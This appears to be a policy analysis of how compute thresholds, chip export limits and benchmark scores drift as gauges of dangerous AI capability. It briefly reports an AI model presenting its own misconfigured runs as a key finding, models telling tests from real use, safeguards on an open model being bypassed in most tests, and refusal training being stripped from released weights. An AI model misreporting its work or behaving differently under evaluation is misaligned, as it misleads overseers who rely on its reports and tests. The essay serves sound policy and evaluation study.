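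AISI's earlier tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on hacking had narrowed by July 2026. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new attack simulations, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released about five months earlier, in June.

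An annual review of a threshold may be too slow for a lag this short. At a catch-up rate of 10, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 2.2 in four months and 3.8 in seven. A capability that first took 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore reappear four months later in an open-weight model trained with just under 10^26. An open-weight developer that matched the leader by using as much compute would still be above the threshold.

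### The dispute over distillation

American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about why the lag is so short. In April 2026, the US government accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of this activity could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

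An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A small amount of the right text can matter a great deal late in training. Fox News reports that Google observed campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models. If 100,000 prompts each produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be a billion tokens, or a ten-thousandth of a 10-trillion-token training run. A model could not learn language and general knowledge from so little text, but DeepSeek's student models learned much of R1's reasoning from only 800,000 examples.

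R1 is also evidence that followers can develop reasoning skills without distillation, because DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without a teacher model's worked examples. Distillation plausibly explains part of the followers' reasoning and agent skills, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason for their overall progress. Their steady lag is consistent with both explanations, since developers would trail if they had to wait for a stronger model to distill from, and also if they had fewer chips.

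If American companies manage to block distillation, the lag should grow under the official's account and change little under the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect distillation campaigns, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

Blocking access to closed models has a limited effect, however, because open-weight models can also serve as teachers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A developer shut out of the best closed models could distill Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, with full access to its probabilities, and lose about three months.

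### After the weights are public

A regulator cannot undo the release of a model's weights. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If a threshold misses a dangerous closed model, the state can still impose conditions on access to it later, but if the model's weights are already public, lowering the threshold affects only later models.

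Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro completed fewer steps. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but Epoch AI's results are consistent with the analysis. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes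 into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

It is less clear whether this capability is as dangerous as people feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview without causing the predicted disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept this view but admitted being nervous about it. An exploit is only one step in an attack, and in the Firefox case the attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but by AISI's figures they have only four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up.

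## How long does a limit on chip performance stay meaningful?

A government can also intervene before a model exists, by restricting exports of the chips used to train and run it. The proxy is then chip speed. The United States has restricted AI chip exports this way since October 2022, and it had already tried limiting supercomputer exports by speed in the 1990s. The earlier limits lasted long enough to show what happens to a fixed speed limit as computers improve.

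### The supercomputer limits

American officials worried that China, Russia and other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export computers above a set speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how that limit changed. The table's limits from 1996 on are those for a group of countries that included China and Russia.

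| Date announced | Speed above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New measure, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops |

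The limit doubled every year on average for a decade; otherwise, ordinary computers would have overtaken it. By 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 1996 limit for military users. Over time, a fixed limit on hardware speed therefore tends to cover more ordinary computers, while a fixed limit on training compute tends to miss more capable models.

The supercomputer limit also missed some powerful systems, because buyers could link many slower machines into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that people had built clusters from readily available parts with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of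 security".

Government departments disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department thought it had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory had told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) later used this point to criticize the government, arguing that by raising the limit to 190,000, the United States would sell countries machines that they had struggled to assemble themselves.

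The new limit shows the risk of raising a threshold to follow the market, because the speed at which a computer became useful for weapons design had not risen with it. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and on what the government thought it could control, rather than on any military use. It matched a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which industry representatives expected to be sold in large numbers in early 2002. By May, only one of the ten companies that the government had named was making one. A 2001 study for the Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers.

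Officials also kept the measure long after experts had lost confidence in it. A Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments judged MTOPS a poor basis for export controls in 1995, eleven years before the change. The replacement came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau, which writes export rules for the Commerce Department, explained that MTOPS included operations on short numbers and so overstated a computer's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. The new measure counted only operations on numbers at least 64 bits (binary digits) long:

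adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × R_vector + 0.3 × R_other

Here R is peak speed in trillions of operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, got the higher weight because they did better on many scientific problems. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors needed one above 2.5 trillion. The bureau acknowledged that China already had clusters among the world's fastest computers, and it stopped controlling widely available machines.

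The limit under the new measure also rose. The president reported increases to Congress in February 2011 and June 2016, according to two Visual Compliance summaries for exporters, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

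The second condition was meant to make clusters less effective, but it also gave chip designers an easy way around the rule. Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and its successor, the H100, in AI computing speed but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to work around the slower links.

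In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), speed alone became enough to restrict a chip. The rule uses two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value across them. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier of lighter controls covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

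The density test makes it harder to get around the limit by dividing a fast chip into slower ones. Cutting an H100 into four equal chips would give each a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but their density would still be 19.4, so the strictest controls would apply. Cutting it into ten would give each a TPP of about 1,580, below every limit. But the buyer would have to link ten chips to replace one H100, which would cost more, use more power and run more slowly.

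The 2023 rule soon proved too broad in one case, restricting Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300 but was not a data-centre product. Within months, Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

### Why a restricted market still got a useful chip

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, a cut-down version of the H100.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
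| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Chip area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H20 fell just outside the second tier, with a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 for training, where arithmetic speed matters most, but the H20 can run a finished model faster than the H100.

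To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. For a model with 40 billion active parameters stored at 8 bits each, that is 40 gigabytes per token, so memory bandwidth limits the H20 to 100 tokens a second and the H100 to 84. The H20's slow arithmetic doesn't lower its limit, because each token takes only about 80 billion operations (two per parameter), and 100 tokens a second uses less than 3 percent of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed.

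This advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then produce a token for each user every time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In this example, the H20 can produce at most about 3,700 tokens a second, however many users it has, while the H100 can reach about 24,700. The H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 users. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Real systems are slower than these maximums, but the example shows why a limit on arithmetic speed restricts training much more than use. Such a limit also restricts reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because chips doing reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks.

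The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use, when it is sold separately. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, but it allowed sales to resume that summer. Before 2006, officials had considered including memory and interconnect bandwidth in the supercomputer measure. They rejected such alternatives because they would have been hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

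### Shorter numbers

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory, and a chip can process more of them per second. TPP allows for this by multiplying speed by bit length, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 can perform:

- 4,800 / 16 = 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits
- 4,800 / 8 = 600 trillion at 8 bits
- 4,800 / 4 = 1,200 trillion at 4 bits

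The formula in effect treats an 8-bit operation as half as valuable as a 16-bit one. That was reasonable while developers needed 16 bits to train a good model. If they can train an equally good model at 8 bits, the same limit allows twice as much useful computation, even though the rule hasn't changed. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly at 8 bits, and developers commonly store finished models at 4 bits.

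Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips at the 4,800 limit and runs them at a third of their top speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a little over three years at 16 bits, but about 19 months at 8 bits. Both runs would count the same toward the compute thresholds in the state laws, which count operations regardless of bit length.

This kind of drift is limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the speed that a given TPP allows, but there is little room left below 4 bits. Ignoring bit length would create the opposite error, since a chip that was fast only on numbers too short to be useful would look very powerful. MTOPS had a similar problem because it counted short operations that were little use in scientific computing. The right weight for a short operation depends on what people can do with it, which changes over time.

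### Three causes of drift

A training project's effective compute can be written as

E = n × s × u × T × a

where n is the number of chips, s the top speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, T the training time and a the efficiency of the training methods. A limit on chip performance restricts only s, so the other four can all rise while the limit stays the same.

Improvements in price-performance mostly increase the number of chips a buyer can afford. Heim and Koessler report that operations per dollar for AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. If chips just under the limit follow that trend, a buyer with a fixed budget can buy twice as many after about two years. As chips improve, more ordinary products also exceed the limit, as desktops did in the supercomputer era and the RTX 4090 did in 2023.

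Better links between chips let developers use more chips on one model and achieve a larger fraction of the chips' speed. This is GAO's objection in a new form, and it is stronger now because AI developers already have the software to train on thousands of linked chips and are doing so. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. One of their proposals is to limit the links between groups of chips rather than the chips themselves. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users but not to exchange the updates that large-scale training requires.

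More efficient training raises *a*, and estimates so far suggest it is the fastest of the three. At a third of its top speed, an H20 performs about 4.3 × 10^20 operations in 100 days. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take about 235,000 H20s running for 100 days. At a catch-up rate of 10, it would take 23,500 a year later and 2,350 the year after that. Over the same two years, the price of an H20-class chip would only halve.

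The three causes call for different corrections. If better hardware has brought harmless products over the limit, regulators can raise it, as officials did repeatedly with the supercomputer limits. But a higher limit increases s, which adds to the effect of better links and more efficient training. A regulator who raises the limit because chips have improved, without checking how many chips buyers can link or what models they can train, may fix the over-capture but create more misses.

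### The rules at the end of 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second, higher set of limits. It did not change the definitions of restricted chips, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 still needs a licence. But for exports from the United States to buyers in China, the bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them.

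The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The new limits are just above the MI325X's figures, much as the 190,000 MTOPS limit matched the Itanium server. In its explanation, the bureau does not connect either limit to what a model trained on such chips could do.

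The rule does more than limit chip performance. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which should make it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name.

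In November the government extended its export limits to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The bureau also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

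This limit, a combined TPP of 12 million, addresses GAO's old complaint because it applies to the total performance of linked machines, not to each machine separately. It corresponds to about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s. Running 16-bit operations at a third of their top speed, chips at the limit would need almost 13 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about nine months to perform the estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

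More efficient training can still weaken a limit on total TPP. At a catch-up rate of 10, the 13 years would shrink to 15 months after one year and to less than seven weeks after two. A company may also be able to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up data centres to be a main subject of the public comments, which close in January 2027.

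### Limiting a rival's total capacity

Defenders of chip limits can answer that the limits were meant to keep a rival's total computing capacity below one's own, never to identify dangerous models. A limit with that aim does not become stale when a small cluster can train a model that once required a large one. The bureau's January rule supports this reading, because the bureau wrote that the conditions should ensure that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

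For that purpose, some kinds of drift matter much less. Better training methods and shorter number formats leave the ratio between the two countries' capacities unchanged, provided both adopt them. Progress in chips even makes a fixed limit more restrictive, because American buyers move on to faster products while China stays below 21,000. The cap on shipments also becomes more restrictive, because the number of chips of a given model that exporters may send to China stops growing once American customers stop buying that model.

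However, limiting the speed of each chip controls total computing capacity only indirectly. A buyer with enough H20s can match the computing capacity of a rival with H100s, but it will need nearly seven times as many chips and pay more for power and networking. Limiting the number of chips controls capacity more directly, but only if officials know where the chips are. American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers in January 2002, and the Chinese authorities controlled the schedule. Ansari finds that the AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not in themselves provide a way to detect diversion through third countries or to stop buyers from combining weaker chips. Chips made in China would add to the country's capacity regardless of the American rules.

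A capacity advantage also protects against any particular dangerous model only for a limited time. If two countries use the same share of their computing for their largest training run, the leader's advantage runs out as fast as a safety margin of the same size. At a catch-up rate of 10, a tenfold advantage lasts a year and a twofold advantage lasts less than four months.

An advantage in computing capacity lasts longer for running models than for developing them. If two countries have equally efficient models and chips, the one with a tenth of the computing can run a tenth as many AI agents, however much the methods improve. As more of the world's computing goes into running models, a limit on capacity could do more to restrict how widely a rival can use a dangerous capability than to keep the rival from getting one.

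The short lag of Chinese open-weight models after four years of controls shows that restricting chips has not kept capabilities from a rival for long. This does not mean the chip rules have failed, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them.

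## Do benchmark scores keep their link with dangerous capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures what a finished model can do, whereas limits on chips and training compute restrict what goes into the model. Compute thresholds drift mainly because models come to need fewer operations to reach the same skill, which doesn't change their benchmark scores. The EU AI Act already lists benchmark results among the factors the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and AI companies use tests to decide how to release their models.

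Benchmark scores diverge from dangerous capability for other reasons too. The best models reach the maximum score on a test, and test questions leak into training data. Many tests measure knowledge, but causing harm takes practical skill. A score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out an ability.

### How quickly models exhaust a test

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based tests. They took the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, and divided it by an estimate of the random error in that gap:

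R = (s1 − s5) / SE, with SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the differences among the top five models. For example, if the leader scores 92 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth model scores 88, the estimated error is 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.84. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached that level. The share was 43 percent among tests less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old.

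The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. Dividing by n shrinks the error in the example to 2.1 points and lowers the index to 0.03, which counts as low saturation. Only 18 percent of the tests stay in the same category after this change, although the ranking of all the tests from most to least saturated barely changes. The formula also gives larger tests a lower index for the same gap in scores, so the finding that larger tests resist saturation is partly a result of the formula.

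Dates for individual tests are easier to interpret. The table combines release dates with results from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What models have to do | Released | Near the top by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | Spring 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 100%) | 3–5 months |
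| CyberGym | Crash programs through known flaws | June 2025 | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | July 2025 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 98%) | 14 months |
| Cybench | Solve professional hacking exercises | August 2024 | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 20 months |

In November 2025, Ho and colleagues still placed FrontierMath Tier 4 among the hardest tests on their common capability scale. Games are also becoming easier for models. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

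How much saturation matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A frontier threshold needs a test that separates the leading models, so a saturated test is useless for it. A threshold for a fixed level of danger doesn't need to separate them. If a regulator knew that a score of 80 percent on Cybench marked the start of serious danger, the test would still show when a small or open-weight model reached that score, even if every leading model had passed it long before. But nobody knows which score marks the start of danger, and models may exhaust a test well before they reach that point. For example, models can solve every problem in a set of competition exercises long before they can break into a defended company.

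### Leaked and faulty questions

When a test's questions or answers appear in the training data, a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, a recent test of AI-written code, the security company Endor Labs had to remove 63 of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training.

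Leaked answers make newer models look more capable than they are, so a score threshold captures models it shouldn't. A compute threshold has the opposite problem, because more efficient training lets capable models fall below it. In hacking, though, memorised answers can still be dangerous, because a model that has memorised a published exploit can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Memorising that exploit doesn't show that the model could attack a flaw nobody has written about.

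SCONE-bench, one of Anthropic's hacking tests, contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview exploited every contract Anthropic tested it on. The model may have read about some of those thefts, and the score does not separate recall from skill.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of their 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence. Even if secrecy does not slow saturation, it can still reduce leaks. Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones, as one would expect if developers prepare for questions they can see.

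Many tests also contain errors. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including leaks and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported on eight tests that Epoch AI had reviewed. The reviewers verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Faulty questions can cap scores well below 100 percent. They can also inflate scores. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym's instructions do not make clear that a model must use the flaw it was given, so some models may crash the program in an easier way.

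### From virology questions to laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in a virus laboratory. When Götting and colleagues published it in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. Judging by those scores, a beginner could get better advice on such problems from o3 than from most virologists.

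Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such advice helps beginners do the work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

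The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI is 6.6 percent, that interval implies a rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 percent. The result is therefore compatible with models greatly reducing beginners' chances or more than doubling them.

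The interval is this wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

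Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate is still the study's most informative result, and it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for users like these.

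The trial's records show some of the reasons high test scores did not carry over. Experts write test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. In the cell-growing task, participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

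The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### High scores and unfinished work

Much newer models show a similar gap in office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI's staff and graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. (Kelly Hong of Epoch AI is not the Hong of the biology trial.) The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent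 on FrontierMath Tier 4, but in one of the office tasks it ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in the next round either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even an index built from many tests did not reflect a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer.

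A model that scores 65 percent may have met the easier criteria first, so it isn't necessarily 65 percent of the way to doing the job. Even so, models may soon be able to do the job. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Several companies treat a model that can automate AI research as dangerous, so tests of AI research match their concerns more closely. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and models that fail to reinvent it may still speed up other parts of research.

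Ordinary benchmarks miss these weaknesses partly because their tasks are well defined and come with the necessary information. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out that this is true even of tests designed to resemble paid work. Making a biological weapon would be a long and messy project, so test scores probably overstate how much a model helps with it. Hacking is closer to a test because it gives quick feedback, but the difference between a test and a real target still matters. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

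### How hard the testers try

A tester decides what instructions and tools a model gets, how many tokens it may use and how many attempts it may make. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and it can change a score as much as a new model does. In Epoch AI's hacking index, most of the published results count one attempt per task, but one of OpenAI's tests counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic's SCONE-bench allows eight. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of independent attempts on every task would score 20 percent with one attempt, 83 percent with eight and 93 percent with 12.

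Models also differ in how much help they need. One person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos Preview finds more with weak instructions than earlier models did, because those needed longer and more detailed ones. If so, a test with simple instructions understates what experts could do with the older models and exaggerates the improvement for them, though the improvement for beginners is real. A regulator would need separate scores for a user who types a simple request and for a skilled team. Even so, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies with early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still depended on people to direct the models and check their work.

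A dangerous model can score below the threshold because testers gave up too early on eliciting its abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### What Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, both of which an attacker needs to do. In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

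For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some people had earlier argued that the two models were about equal. According to Epoch AI, several of their tests were close to saturation, so the stronger model had little room to score higher, and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only when testers tried the final version and researchers released harder tests.

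The best models had already saturated every public test of finding flaws that Epoch AI knew of, so Epoch AI looked at what happened in practice. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview was 142 percent above the 2025 average. In May, it was 262 percent above that average. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and a bigger search finds more flaws with any model.

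Evidence from individual projects is mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

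A single hacking score would have hidden this difference, which matters for policy because the two skills call for different defences. If models mainly get better at exploiting known flaws, installing fixes quickly gives a good deal of protection, but it gives none against a flaw that only the attacker has found.

### Tests that rule danger out

Since a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, companies often use tests to show that it isn't. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks typically describe a dangerous level of ability in words, such as being able to give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. The company then picks tests that any model at that level ought to pass. If a new model fails them even though testers have done a good job of drawing out its abilities, the company concludes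 that it is below the dangerous level. If the model passes, the company cannot conclude much, because harmless models may pass too.

Suppose that 20 percent of new models have the dangerous capability and that all of those models pass the test. When only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the capability from 20 to 71 percent. Once 90 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 22 percent. A fail still rules out the capability, but the share of models that fail drops from 72 to 8 percent.

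Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their biology tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices. One of these models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and which participants later used in the novice trial. The trial does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary, since the interval around its estimate includes a more than twofold benefit. It also suggests that better tests can be slow, because its results came out in February 2026, nine months after the model.

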